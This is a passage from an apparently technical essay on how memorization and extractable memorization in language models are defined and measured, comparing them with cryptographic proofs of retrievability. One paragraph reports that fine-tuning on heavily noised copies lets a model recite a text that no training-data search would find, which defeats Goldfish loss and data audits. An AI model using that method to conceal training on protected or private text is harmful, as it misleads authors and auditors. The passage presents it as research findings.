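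Many of the texts that survived exact removal came from web pages built on a template. One was from a genealogy site's page about the origin and coat of arms of the Irish McSweeney family. The site has the same page for other surnames, so a model can learn the template from those and copy "McSweeney" from the prompt. With the five-token filter, the surviving texts were more often simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a replication of the exact-removal experiment with OLMo 2 1B. The texts that the original model could complete in that experiment included many software licences and other boilerplate.

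Liu and colleagues also deliberately taught models to complete a text without showing it to them intact. For fine-tuning, they made up to 2,000 altered copies of each of three recent texts, including a news article and a blog post, each about 1,000 characters long. In one version, they replaced about half the tokens in every copy with random ones, at different positions each time. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to produce the original exactly. Randomly switching letters between upper and lower case also generally worked, but cutting the text into short chunks mostly failed.

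A developer could therefore train a model to recite a text even though a search of the training data would find no long match. The experiment also shows a weakness in Goldfish loss, the defence the Apertus developers used. If the data contain several versions of a text and training skips different tokens in each, the model may be able to reconstruct the text.

### Counting memorization in bits

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object to extraction-based definitions more generally. Suppose the training data include the question "What is 2^100?" and its 31-digit answer. A model that outputs the right digits passes the prefix test, but it may have calculated them. Limiting the prompt's length doesn't help, since the question is already short.

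They propose to measure memorization by compression instead. A program can use a language model to compress text, and the more probable the model finds a text, the shorter the compressed version. A text with a probability of 1/2^k takes about k bits. To subtract what anyone could predict, Morris and colleagues compare the model under study with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the language:

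memorized bits = log₂(the higher of the two models' probabilities) − log₂(the reference model's probability)

If the reference model gives a text a probability of 2^−80 and the model under study gives it 2^−50, the model has memorized 30 bits of the text. If both models can calculate 2^100, the answer counts for almost nothing. (In the experiments on real text, the reference model had trained on a larger dataset that included the same texts. It may have memorized some of them too, in which case the measure is too low.)

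Random text is unpredictable, so every bit a model saves in encoding it must come from memorization. Morris and colleagues trained small models on strings of 64 random tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, which contain 704 bits each. The models memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a million parameters could hold roughly 5,100 such strings.

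If the same figure applies to a model with 8 billion parameters, the model can hold about 29 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, as in one model the paper mentions, this comes to less than 0.002 bits per token. Such a model can have memorized only a tiny part of its training data, but that part could include entire works. *The Great Gatsby* takes up about 2.2 million bits uncompressed, so the model would have room for over 13,000 books of that length.

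Morris and colleagues then trained models on deduplicated web text and ran the prefix test on both the training texts and 10,000 unseen texts. With very small training sets, the models completed every training text from a 32-token prefix. As the training set grew, this rate fell and levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for the unseen texts. They conclude that with enough deduplicated data, "all successful training data extraction is attributable to generalization".

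This is the strongest evidence for the sceptics, because a researcher who tested only the training texts would have mistaken the whole remaining rate for memorization. But the evidence applies to training sets without repeats. Real training data contain many copies of popular works, and the *Hubble* experiments showed how much repetition increases memorization. Even with deduplicated data, Morris and colleagues found individual texts that a model had clearly memorized. For example, a 20-million-parameter model trained mostly on English reproduced a whole Japanese passage from a single token.

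### Ranking a text among unseen ones

Morris and colleagues could recognize predictable completions because they also tested unseen text. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of comparison into a formal test. They agree that completing a text doesn't by itself prove memorization. Under their test, a researcher must show that the model gives the text a higher probability than it gives to comparable texts it can't have memorized.

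The text under test is the candidate, and the comparable unseen texts are the controls. The controls should match the candidate in type of source, format and length, and the researcher must use the same prompting method, decoding rule and scoring for all of them. The score is usually the generation probability. Earlier researchers also tried their methods on unseen emails and newer books, but as an informal check, without using the results to set a threshold.

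With N controls, the researcher calculates a conformal p-value:

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

If three of 99 controls score at least as high as the candidate, p is 4/100. If the candidate scores higher than all 99, p is 1/100.

The p-value limits false positives for a simple reason. Suppose the candidate is really a non-member, and the researcher chose it in the same way as the controls. It is then just one of 100 texts of the same kind, so it is equally likely to have any rank from first to hundredth. Its chance of ranking first is 1%, and its chance of ranking among the top five is 5%. In general, if a researcher claims memorization only when the candidate ranks in the top K, the probability of a false positive is at most

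K / (N + 1)

Ties count against the candidate, so they can only make false positives rarer. The argument assumes only exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 100 texts would not change the probabilities. It requires no knowledge of how the model works or how its scores are distributed.

With 99 controls, the lowest false-positive rate anyone can certify is 1%, because a candidate that beats every control has a p-value of 1%. A researcher who wanted a rate of 0.5% could therefore never claim memorization. A rate of 0.1% requires at least 999 controls.

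A canary's exposure is based on the same kind of ranking. Drawing the canary at random guarantees exchangeability, but for ordinary text researchers have to find controls that are similar enough.

The guarantee is also an average over the sets of controls that a researcher might have drawn. Some sets contain unusually unpredictable texts, which makes the threshold too low. With 99 controls and a threshold at the highest score, the true false-positive rate exceeds 3% only if none of the controls belongs to the most predictable 3% of such texts, which has a probability of 0.97^99, or about 5%. By the same calculation, the true rate exceeds 1% in about 37% of cases.

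Each candidate tested also adds its own risk of a false positive. At a false positive rate of 1%, a researcher who tests 5,000 non-members should expect about 50 false positives. Under a standard correction for multiple tests, keeping the chance of even one false positive among 5,000 candidates below 0.1% would require about five million controls.

### Wikipedia passages in OLMo 2

Cooper and colleagues tried the comparison on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data end in December 2023. Their candidates were 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries dated between 2021 and the cutoff, and their controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. They prompted the model with 50 tokens and tested endings of 10 and 50 tokens.

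| | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages that greedy decoding completed | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| Certified false-positive rate for greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Probability needed to hold false positives to about 0.1% | 0.95 | 0.0000089 |
| Training passages above that probability, minus the false-positive rate | 1.06% | 2.64% |

For the short endings, the false-positive rate is about a quarter of the apparent extraction rate (1.84/7.54 ≈ 24%). The comparison doesn't show which completed passages the model had merely predicted, but a study that reported 7.54% as the memorization rate would overstate it. The five-word matches in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* are even shorter than these endings.

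The 0.04% for long endings comes from the model completing a single control passage, which turned out to contain text from before the cutoff. The model therefore didn't complete any genuinely unseen 50-token ending.

The lower half of the table uses exact generation probabilities instead of one greedy output. Many unseen 10-token endings are so predictable that a candidate needs a probability of 95% to stand out from them. For 50-token endings, about 0.001% is enough. The studies of books in Llama 3.1 counted a suffix only if its probability was at least 0.1%, a threshold more than 100 times as high.

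Longer endings provide more evidence of memorization, although the model produces them less often. The difference between the two greedy rates is largest for endings of about three tokens, but at that length the model also completes about 22% of unseen passages.

### Four books in Llama 3.1

When the question is how much of a single book a model has memorized, there is no population of passages to sample. Cooper and colleagues instead paired four books from Llama 3.1's training data with newer books by the same authors, published after the model's cutoff. They used Llama 3.1 70B to compute the probability of every overlapping 50-token suffix. In each pair, the highest probability in the newer book, rounded up to a power of ten, became the threshold for the older one.

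| Book in the training data | Newer book by the same author | Share of text above the threshold | Share above a threshold 100,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | one passage | at most one passage |

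The thresholds range from 10^−27 to 10^−21. They are this small because the probability of a suffix is the product of 50 token probabilities. A suffix reaches 10^−21 if the model gives each token a probability of about 38%. Even the most predictable passage in an unseen novel has a lower probability than that suffix.

The comparison has no certified false-positive rate. Neighbouring suffixes share most of their text, so thousands of suffixes from one book are not thousands of independent controls. Two unseen books are equally likely to contain the single most probable passage, so one passage above the threshold, as in *Killer Instinct*, is no evidence of memorization. More than half of a book above the threshold is evidence, since the threshold is set so that nothing in the control book exceeds it.

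Hardly anyone could extract most of these passages. If a suffix has a probability of 10^−21, someone would need about 3 × 10^21 tries for a 95% chance of generating it. At 1,000 tries per second, this would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. Cooper and colleagues therefore also calculated how much of *The Da Vinci Code* someone could recover with 100,000 tries per passage, and found 12.3% word for word, or 18.7% if they allow up to five token edits.

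So more than half of the novel lies between the two limits. Its passages are far more probable than comparable unseen text, which is evidence that the model memorized them, but nobody could realistically extract them by sampling.

### The 2026 definition

The revised definition of extractable memorization fixes an extraction procedure, a query budget n and a small tolerance δ. Cooper and colleagues call a text extractably memorized if it meets two conditions:

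- **Evidence.** Its score is above the threshold from the matched comparison.
- **Recovery.** The procedure produces it within n queries with a probability of at least 1 − δ.

The queries may be random samples, or the researcher may use another decoding method of comparable cost, such as beam search. The following cases show what each condition excludes, with a budget of 100,000 queries and a tolerance of 5%:

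| Text | Evidence | Recovery | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sentence that the prompt asks the model to repeat | no | yes | no claim |
| The digits of 2^100, from a model that is just as good at similar sums | no | yes | no claim |
| A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 10^−12 | yes | no | memorized, but not extractably |
| A passage of *The Da Vinci Code* with a probability of 1% | yes | yes | extractably memorized |

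The definition does not specify a correct budget or which controls to use, so two researchers can reach different results for the same model and text. A claim is meaningful only if it is reported with its budget and controls.

### How good the controls have to be

The guarantee depends on how well the controls match the candidates. Cooper and colleagues say that some mismatch can remain no matter how carefully researchers choose the controls. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates would be without memorization, the threshold will be too low, and the actual false-positive rate will be higher than the certified one.

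Using the cutoff date to separate members from non-members can cause such a mismatch. OLMo 2 trained on news from 2022, so it may be able to fill in the winner's name in a Wikipedia entry about a 2022 election without having memorized the entry. It had no such news to learn from for an election in late 2024. This could explain part of the difference for 10-token endings, some of which consist mostly of a name or a date, but it is much less likely to explain exact matches of 50 tokens.

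Famous books raise a similar problem. Reviews, summaries and fan sites describe the plot of *The Da Vinci Code*, and a model that has read them might find the novel's text more predictable than that of a new book, even one with the same author and hero. Over half the novel stays above a threshold 100,000 times higher, but over 50 tokens that is a factor of only about 1.26 per token, for example from 38% to 48%. A modest advantage at every token could produce a difference that large. *Killer Instinct* shows that a book doesn't score higher just because it is older, but it is much less famous than *The Da Vinci Code*.

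The passages near the threshold are therefore the least certain cases of memorization. Passages that someone could recover within 100,000 queries have a typical probability of at least 81% per token, more than double the 38% at the threshold, and knowing the plot can hardly explain probabilities that high.

A single text can also be mismatched with its controls. Suppose a researcher tests a list of Roman numerals against 99 passages of ordinary prose. The list will probably score higher than all of them and get a p-value of 1%, although any good model can continue it without having memorized it. This is consistent with the guarantee, which covers only candidates drawn in the same way as the controls. Among such candidates, the false positives will mostly be unusually predictable texts. A researcher testing a list of numerals should compare it with other lists.

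Controls can also contain text that the model was trained on. A new Wikipedia entry may reuse an old one, and *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven". Such passages score high and raise the threshold, so the test underestimates memorization. Cooper and colleagues found earlier text in 12 of their 5,000 Wikipedia controls. With the threshold set at the highest control score, removing these 12 raised the measured memorization rate for 50-token endings from 0.44% to 3.06%.

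Cleaning the controls requires some judgement. For the books, the researchers removed quotations from sources older than the cutoff, because the model had certainly or probably trained on them. If it had not trained on them, removing them could lower the threshold too far. A researcher could produce memorization claims by looking for reasons to exclude only the highest-scoring controls, so it matters that others can check what was excluded and why.

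Some books have no matched control. Arthur Conan Doyle's Sherlock Holmes stories, for example, are almost certainly in every large training set, and there will be no new ones by him. Cooper and colleagues suggest comparing such books with other unseen mysteries or with English prose in general, and qualifying the claim accordingly. They did something similar in their own experiments by applying the highest of the four thresholds, 10^−21, to every book they tested. A control that is valid for one model also may not be valid for a later one. Llama 3.1 can't have trained on a novel from 2025, but a model with newer training data might have.

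A text that fails the comparison may still be in the weights, so the researcher makes no claim about it. The low result for *Killer Instinct* doesn't show that Llama 3.1 70B failed to memorize the book. Two of the 12 contaminated Wikipedia controls scored exactly zero, although the model had probably seen their text. Morris and colleagues found cases where they could tell training texts from unseen ones almost perfectly by their loss, but the prefix test extracted none. The conformal test limits false positives but doesn't limit how much memorization it misses.

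### Whether near-duplicates answer the sceptics

Cooper and colleagues also dispute that the completed texts in the two sceptical studies were unseen. They count a text as a member if the training data contain a near-copy of it, and they point out that neither study removed near-copies of training data from the texts it treated as non-members. On this view, a model that completes the McSweeney page after its removal from the training data has memorized the site's other pages, so the completion still counts as memorization.

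This reply is convincing for most of the 40%, and the best evidence for it comes from Liu and colleagues. They searched the original training data for texts similar to a few randomly chosen surviving texts, and found near-duplicates every time. They also found no case of what they call creative generalization, in which a model completes a text that is neither close to its training data nor a recognizable pattern. They mainly criticized the definition of membership by exact overlap, and the two groups agree on that point.

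But the reply depends on how close a near-copy has to be. Liu and colleagues searched for texts fewer than 20 edits away, whereas the near-verbatim tests on books allowed only five. Some template pages would count as non-members again under a strict limit, while under a loose one a positive result shows only that the model saw something similar. That may not be enough for an author trying to prove that a company used a particular document.

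A model can produce the Roman numerals or the digits of 2^100 by following a rule, so near-duplicates don't explain these cases either. Only a comparison with similar lists and calculations can show whether the model is following a rule.

The reply to Morris and colleagues is less conclusive. They removed duplicates, but if near-copies remained, some of the supposedly unseen texts would have closely resembled training texts. The equal rates for training and unseen texts could then reflect memorized templates in both groups instead of generalization. Settling this would require counting how many of the completed test texts had near-copies in the training set.

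The fine-tuning experiments are a harder case for any definition based on membership. When half the tokens in every training copy are random, no copy of a 50-token passage is within five edits of the original, so the original counts as a non-member. Yet the fine-tuned model completes it exactly, and would easily do better on it than on a set of matched controls. The 2026 definition would count this as a false positive, even though the model got the text from its training data, where every token of the original appeared many times. The completion is good evidence that the model now holds the text, even though it does little to show that the intact document was in the training set.

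## Facts a model can use but not recite, and text it can recite but not use

All the tests so far compare strings, but people often care more about the content. Comparing strings can miss information that a model holds. If a chatbot reveals a patient's diagnosis, the leak is serious even if no 50 tokens match the medical record. Comparing strings can also make a model seem to have usable knowledge when it doesn't, because a model may recite a chapter perfectly but be unable to answer questions about it.

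### Near-copies and translations

In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) tested how much memorized text gets past a filter that blocks exact matches. If a new token would complete a run of ten tokens that appears at least ten times in The Pile, the filter makes the model choose a different one. GPT-Neo still produced close copies of some passages. It changed the spelling or punctuation, or wrote "&" instead of "and", and then continued with the original text.

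They also repeated the GPT-Neo prefix test without the filter and counted close matches as well as exact ones. In the worst case, this doubled the share of passages counted as memorized. They measured closeness with BLEU, a machine translation score based on shared short word sequences, and chose the cut-off by reading examples. They warn that this method may count too many passages or too few. Like the later near-verbatim tests on books, this test still requires much of the wording to match.

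A translation may share no words with the original. In *OWL*, Srivastava, Korukluoglu and colleagues (2025) tested models on 31,500 excerpts from 20 books in ten languages. They had new translations made into six languages with little text online, including Tahitian and Sesotho. The models had to name the book and its author, fill in a missing character name, or continue the passage. The models consistently recalled content across languages, even when the training data contained no direct translation.

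These tasks don't all require the same knowledge. A model could recognize a famous novel from its characters and plot without having memorized the passage. The results are good evidence that models store information about books in a form that doesn't depend on one language, but they don't show that the models store every sentence.

### Answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A model may also hold a fact that doesn't appear in its output in any wording. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for such facts in a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text.

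For each question, they score a set of correct and incorrect answers. They define the model's knowledge of the fact as the share of correct-incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The result depends on the scoring method, so they compare methods that use only the model's output probabilities with one that uses its hidden states. If the method that uses hidden states ranks the answers better than all the others, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

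One of their questions is which company produces the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows how three methods scored six answers from Gemma 2 9B. In the second method, the researchers show the model an answer and measure the probability that it responds "True".

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Score from hidden states |
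|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

The main experiment used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. To score the hidden states, they trained a linear classifier on a separate set of questions to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

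The classifier ranked answers better than every external method for all three models and all four kinds of fact. The gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced the correct answer in 1,000 tries.

The classifier is unlikely to have supplied these answers itself, since it was trained on other facts. It also can't have succeeded by favouring answers the model rarely gives. In its training data, the correct answers were the model's first choices and the incorrect ones came from random sampling, so any bias based on frequency would probably have favoured answers the model gives often.

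But the classifier, like the storage client's secret hash in list decoding, can pick out the right answer only if it is already on the list of candidates. Using the classifier to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the correct answer was added to the lists that lacked it, accuracy reached 32.0%.

The study has other limits. Larger models were too expensive to test. Its definition covers every phrasing of a question, but the experiment used only one phrasing per question. A single mislabelled answer can also change whether the model counts as knowing a fact perfectly.

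### Finding a prompt that works

A model that seems unable to recall a fact may just need a different prompt. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models. They count a fact as encoded if the model can supply it after reading the article's preceding text, typically about 100 words. They count it as known if the model can answer four questions about it without that context. Two questions follow the direction of the article, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two reverse it, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

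GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them directly. When the models could reason before answering, failures fell to 11–12%. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the main problem for such models is accessing facts they have already encoded. They suggest that hidden knowledge may also consist of facts that a model recalls only in the right context.

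Part of the gap comes from the definitions of the two terms. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tests, but as known only if it passes all four. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing any one test, independently of the others. It would encode 99% of the facts and know only 66%, even though the tests were equally hard. In practice, results on different tests of the same fact are not independent, so the effect is probably smaller.

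Comparisons between similar questions avoid the problem. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the article's direction and 74% when the question was reversed. With multiple-choice questions, the reverse direction was no harder for any of the 13 models. This supports the idea that the models hold some facts they can recognize but not produce on request.

Further training can make such facts easier to produce. Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used reinforcement learning to reward models for correct answers. They removed test questions about any fact in the training set, so the models couldn't have learned the answers during this stage. On one set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Across three models and three sets, the relative gain was about 27%. Accuracy barely changed on SimpleQA, a harder set on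 which the original models answered only about one question in 20 correctly.

The original models could usually produce the newly correct answers within 256 tries. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that training made answers the models already knew their most likely outputs. But more tries also make a lucky guess more likely. A model that picks at random from 100 plausible answers on each try has about a 92% chance of finding the right one within 256 tries. The improvement in first answers is therefore better evidence of knowledge than success within many tries.

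A hint can also help a model produce an answer, though the hint may reveal part of that answer. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on English questions with answers of two or more tokens. Giving them a random token instead lowered accuracy.

The correct first token alone may be enough to pick out the answer from a short list. To separate recognition from this effect, Sok and colleagues compared correct first tokens with incorrect ones that led to the same type of answer and had been equally likely under the model. The models continued more confidently from the correct ones. This suggests that the models contained some information about the answer, but they rarely produced the correct first token without help.

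### Recitation without usable facts

A model can also complete a passage without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with biographies of 100,000 invented people, each giving six facts such as birth date, university and employer. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, then trained them further on questions about half the people and tested them on the other half.

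The models learned the biographies almost perfectly. When they reached a fact in a biography, they predicted its first token correctly more than 99% of the time. But their accuracy on questions depended on how the training data had presented the facts:

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Correct answers about people in the test half |
|---|---|
| One version | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
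| One wording, with the facts in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in different orders | 96.6% |

A larger model that had seen each biography 1,350 times still failed with only one version.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained classifiers to read facts from the models' hidden states at different points in a biography. With one version per person, a classifier could identify the employer only 2% of the time until just before the text named it, when accuracy jumped to 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to the preceding details, such as birth date and university, instead of to the person's name, so a question containing only the name lacked the cues it needed. With varied biographies, the classifier could identify nearly all the facts from the name alone.

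Later work supports the finding about varied data. *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025) reports a similar experiment in which three versions of each biography led to much higher accuracy on questions than a single version did. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) adapts the same biographies and also treats varied wording as necessary for usable knowledge.

But variation isn't always necessary. In Allen-Zhu and Li's own experiments, models reached 86.6% with one version of each biography if the training data included the questions about half the people from the start. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) found another exception in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*. They made existing models memorize pairs of names joined by a meaningless token, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". They then briefly trained the models on ordinary questions about some of the pairs,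 such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?"

With 50 pairs and one form of question, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 36% to 76%. All eight tested models improved. More repetition in the first stage also helped. For facts about authors, accuracy on new wordings was 35% after three passes through the pairs and 98% after 20.

The two results may be compatible. In Wu and colleagues' data, the answer comes right after the person's name, so the model has no intervening facts to rely on. In the single-version biographies, the birth date was the first fact after the name and the only one that models could often give when asked (33% accuracy). Wu and colleagues also started with models that could already answer questions, while Allen-Zhu and Li trained theirs from scratch. So rote learning doesn't always make facts unusable, but a fact's position in the text may matter a great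 deal.

A model can also have trouble retrieving a sentence from the middle of a passage it has memorized. In *Beyond Memorization*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-2 to recite Wikipedia passages when given an identification number. It reproduced 95% of them exactly, and did equally well with passages of random characters. In a related test with article titles as identifiers, they asked for a specific sentence from a passage. The model gave the right sentence only 34.5% of the time, and most of its correct answers were first sentences.

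They then asked questions about the numbered passages:

| What the model had to work with | Exact answers |
|---|---|
| No memorized passages | 9.0% |
| Memorized passages and the right number | 24.3% |
| Memorized passages and a wrong number | 23.3% |
| Memorized passages and the right number, reciting the passage first | 57.7% |
| The passage itself in the prompt | 73.7% |

The right number hardly helped until the model recited the passage. The text was then in its context, and the model could look for the answer there much as it would in a passage the user supplied.

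### What an encrypted file shows about recovery

Storage makes it easier to see why reciting text and being able to use its content are different abilities. If the encrypted file in Juels and Kaliski's sentinel scheme is a contract, the server can pass every audit without being able to identify who signed it.

Suppose another server receives the contract unencrypted, writes an accurate summary and deletes the original. It can answer questions about the signatories and the terms, but it will fail the audits because it can't return the requested blocks. The protocol gives the right result for both servers, and would work equally well for a file of random noise, because retrievability requires the server to have a particular string of bits but not to be able to interpret it.

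Extraction tests that compare a model's output with a training text have the same limitation, since they don't show whether the model can use the facts in the text. GPT-2 could recite random characters, which contain nothing to understand, and a model that fails to recite a text's facts may still have them.

The comparison is limited because the storage server lacks the client's key, so it can't read the contract even after outputting every encrypted block. GPT-2 needed no key, and after reciting a passage it could answer many of the questions it had failed before. Someone else could also read the passage and find the answer.

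In discussing their biography experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li write that learning text by rote without variation may be a "total waste of model capacity". That may be true for someone who wants direct answers, but the memorized text is still useful to someone who wants the text itself. If a model had memorized a real person's medical history this way, a prompt with its opening words might reveal the rest, even if the model couldn't answer questions about it. A developer who tested for private information only by asking questions could miss the leak.

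### Testing whether a model holds a fact

A recovery test for facts needs to ask several questions about each fact rather than rely on a single prompt and an exact match, and the questions may need to differ in more than wording. Calderon and colleagues, whose models had learned from large and varied collections of text, found no significant effect of wording in 104 statistical tests, but reversing the question often lowered accuracy. Wording mattered much more for the names that Wu and colleagues' model had learned by rote. After training on one form of question, the model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.79 with that form and 0.17 with others.

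Researchers also have to decide how many of the questions a model must answer correctly. Adding questions makes the test easier if one correct answer is enough, but harder if the model must get all of them right. Studies that use different rules can therefore report different amounts of knowledge for the same model.

The test also needs a standard for correct answers. A storage client can compare hashes, but "NYC" and "New York City" are both correct answers to the same question, and a birth year is only partly correct if the question asks for a date. Allen-Zhu and Li could require exact matches because they had invented the facts and fixed their format. For real facts, researchers usually have another language model judge the answers. Yang and colleagues checked their judge against people on 200 answers and found 92% agreement. The judge never accepted an answer that people rejected, so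 its errors would have lowered the measured accuracy.

Finally, researchers need to know how often a model would be right by guessing. Allen-Zhu and Li drew birth dates at random from 67,200 possibilities, so a lucky guess was very unlikely. But they set each person's city of work by employer, and many employers were in New York. A model that always answered "New York" would have got some of those questions right without learning anything about the people. In the GPT-2 experiment, the model answered 9% of the questions correctly without having memorized the passages, so only the improvement over 9% is evidence that the passages helped. The baseline must also allow the same number of tries as the test it is compared with.

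Tests that use invented facts still need a baseline. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes a set of documents about made-up events, with questions that test what models learn from them. Training on the documents improved the models' answers, but some results suggest that the models may have relied on general patterns in the fictional data instead of the individual facts. For example, a model might learn which kinds of names and places such stories tend to contain. Researchers can measure this effect by randomly withholding some documents from training and asking questions about those too, much as Wei and colleagues withheld some passages in *Hubble*.

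## The two definitions compared term by term

Both definitions count a text as held if someone can get it out of the system. They differ in how much a successful test proves and in what the tester has to supply. The table lists eight differences and whether a better design could remove them. The comparison and any inferences in this section without a named source are original analysis.

| | Proof of retrievability | Extraction test for memorization | Could design remove the difference? |
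|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | A guarantee about a protocol, for every efficient server | A finding about one model, one text and one procedure | Not for ordinary text |
| Audit | A cheap test that implies recovery | The recovery itself | Partly, by sampling passages |
| Failure | A server without a recoverable file usually fails | A model that fails may still hold the text | No |
| Redundancy | The client encodes the file first | Nobody encodes a book before training | Only for planted text |
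| Help for the extractor | A short key | A prefix or a searched prompt | Largely |
| Behaviour under questioning | The definition assumes a fixed snapshot | Open weights are one, but chat models may refuse or filter | Yes, with access to the weights |
| Efficiency | Fast recovery, or recovery at any speed | Recovery within a budget, or memorization beyond it | Partly, by better search |
| Motive | The server wants to be believed to hold the file | The developer often wants to be believed not to hold the text | No |

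### A guarantee and a measurement

One proof that a storage scheme satisfies the 2007 definition covers every efficient server and every file, even a file that a dishonest server chose. The client then only needs to run audits to apply the proof to their own server.

An extraction result covers much less than a proof of retrievability. Cooper and colleagues define an extraction procedure by five fixed components: the model, the decoding rule, the rule for choosing prompts, the score, and the rule that turns a score into a claim. Changing any of these may change the result. For example, one *Harry Potter* novel can be extracted almost entirely from Llama 3.1 70B but hardly at all from Pythia 12B, though both models were trained on it.

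A proof of retrievability covers every efficient server, including one that keeps the client's file in the weights of a language model, so this difference doesn't come from the use of a neural network. Suppose a provider trains a model on the encoded blocks of a 1-gigabyte file, deletes the blocks, and answers audits by prompting the model with block numbers. If the provider passes often enough, the usual proof shows that the client can recover the file.

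Morris and colleagues estimated that models can memorize about 3.6 bits per parameter. If the error-correcting code makes a 1-gigabyte file a third larger, the provider would need a model with about 3 billion parameters to store it, which would take up 6 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. This would waste space, but the client would have the same guarantee as if the provider stored the file on a hard disk.

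Before handing over a file, the client in a proof of retrievability encodes it, keeps a secret key, and agrees with the server on how to request blocks. The guarantee depends on these steps. An ordinary book goes into a training set without them, so there is no protocol to which the guarantee could apply.

Differential privacy gives a guarantee that covers every training record, but the guarantee is an upper limit on what a model holds, and it is weaker for text that appears in many records. Nobody can prove in advance that a model that passes a short test on an ordinary book also holds the rest of the book.

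### Short audits and whole books

In the simplest proof of retrievability that Dodis and colleagues describe, the client signs the file and the server sends back the whole file and signature at every audit. Extraction tests work in much the same way, since they recover a text to show that it can be recovered.

Practical storage schemes use answers much shorter than the file. In Juels and Kaliski's 2-gigabyte example, an audit returns 1,000 sentinels totaling 16,000 bytes, less than a hundred-thousandth of the file. Researchers with a model's weights can also save work by computing a passage's generation probability without sampling. But they have to do this for each passage, and the result for one passage doesn't guarantee anything about another.

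A short audit is enough for a file because the client adds redundancy with an error-correcting code. Dodis and colleagues show that if the client adds only 1% to the size of the file, the server has to read about 100 times as many blocks per audit as it would if the client doubled the size. If the client adds nothing, the server has to read the whole file every time. An ordinary book has no added redundancy, so a tester who wants to know whether a model holds all of it has to test all of it. Cooper and colleagues did this for the books they studied by scoring every overlapping suffix.

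A tester can estimate how much of a book the model can reproduce by scoring a random sample of passages. With 1,000 passages, the margin of error is about three percentage points at most, which would easily distinguish *Harry Potter* from *Sandman Slim* in Llama 3.1 70B. But even an estimate as high as 90% wouldn't help anyone recover the rest of the book.

The results for *The Da Vinci Code* show how much difference a code would make. With 100,000 tries per passage, someone could recover 12.3% of the novel word for word from Llama 3.1 70B. An erasure code is an error-correcting code for missing blocks, and an ideal one can rebuild a file from any set of encoded blocks that together are as long as the original. For any 12.3% of the encoded blocks to be enough, the encoded version would have to be

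1 / 0.123 ≈ 8.1

times as long as the novel. If the novel had 1,000 blocks, the encoded version would have about 8,130, and any 1,000 of them would be enough to rebuild it. By the same formula, recovery from any three quarters of the blocks requires a file only a third larger, as in the basic storage scheme. The published novel has no such code, so 12.3% recovered remains 12.3%.

Training sets often contain many copies of a popular book. More copies make the model more likely to memorize each passage, but they don't let anyone calculate a missing chapter from the others. An error-correcting code does allow this kind of recovery, because each redundant block depends on many parts of the file and can replace any of them.

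An extraction test on ordinary prose is closer to provable data possession, a related storage check from 2007. *Multi-prover Proof-of-Retrievability* (2016) describes provable data possession as slightly weaker than a proof of retrievability because some blocks might not be recoverable. Likewise, an extraction test on a book supports a claim only about the extracted passages, not the whole book.

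Researchers could add an error-correcting code to text that they plant in training data. For example, they could split a long random string into pieces, plant these along with redundant pieces calculated from the string, and try to rebuild the string from whatever the model reproduces. This would work only if the model memorized enough of the pieces. An author can't do the same with a novel, because readers don't want an encoded version.

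### What a failed test shows

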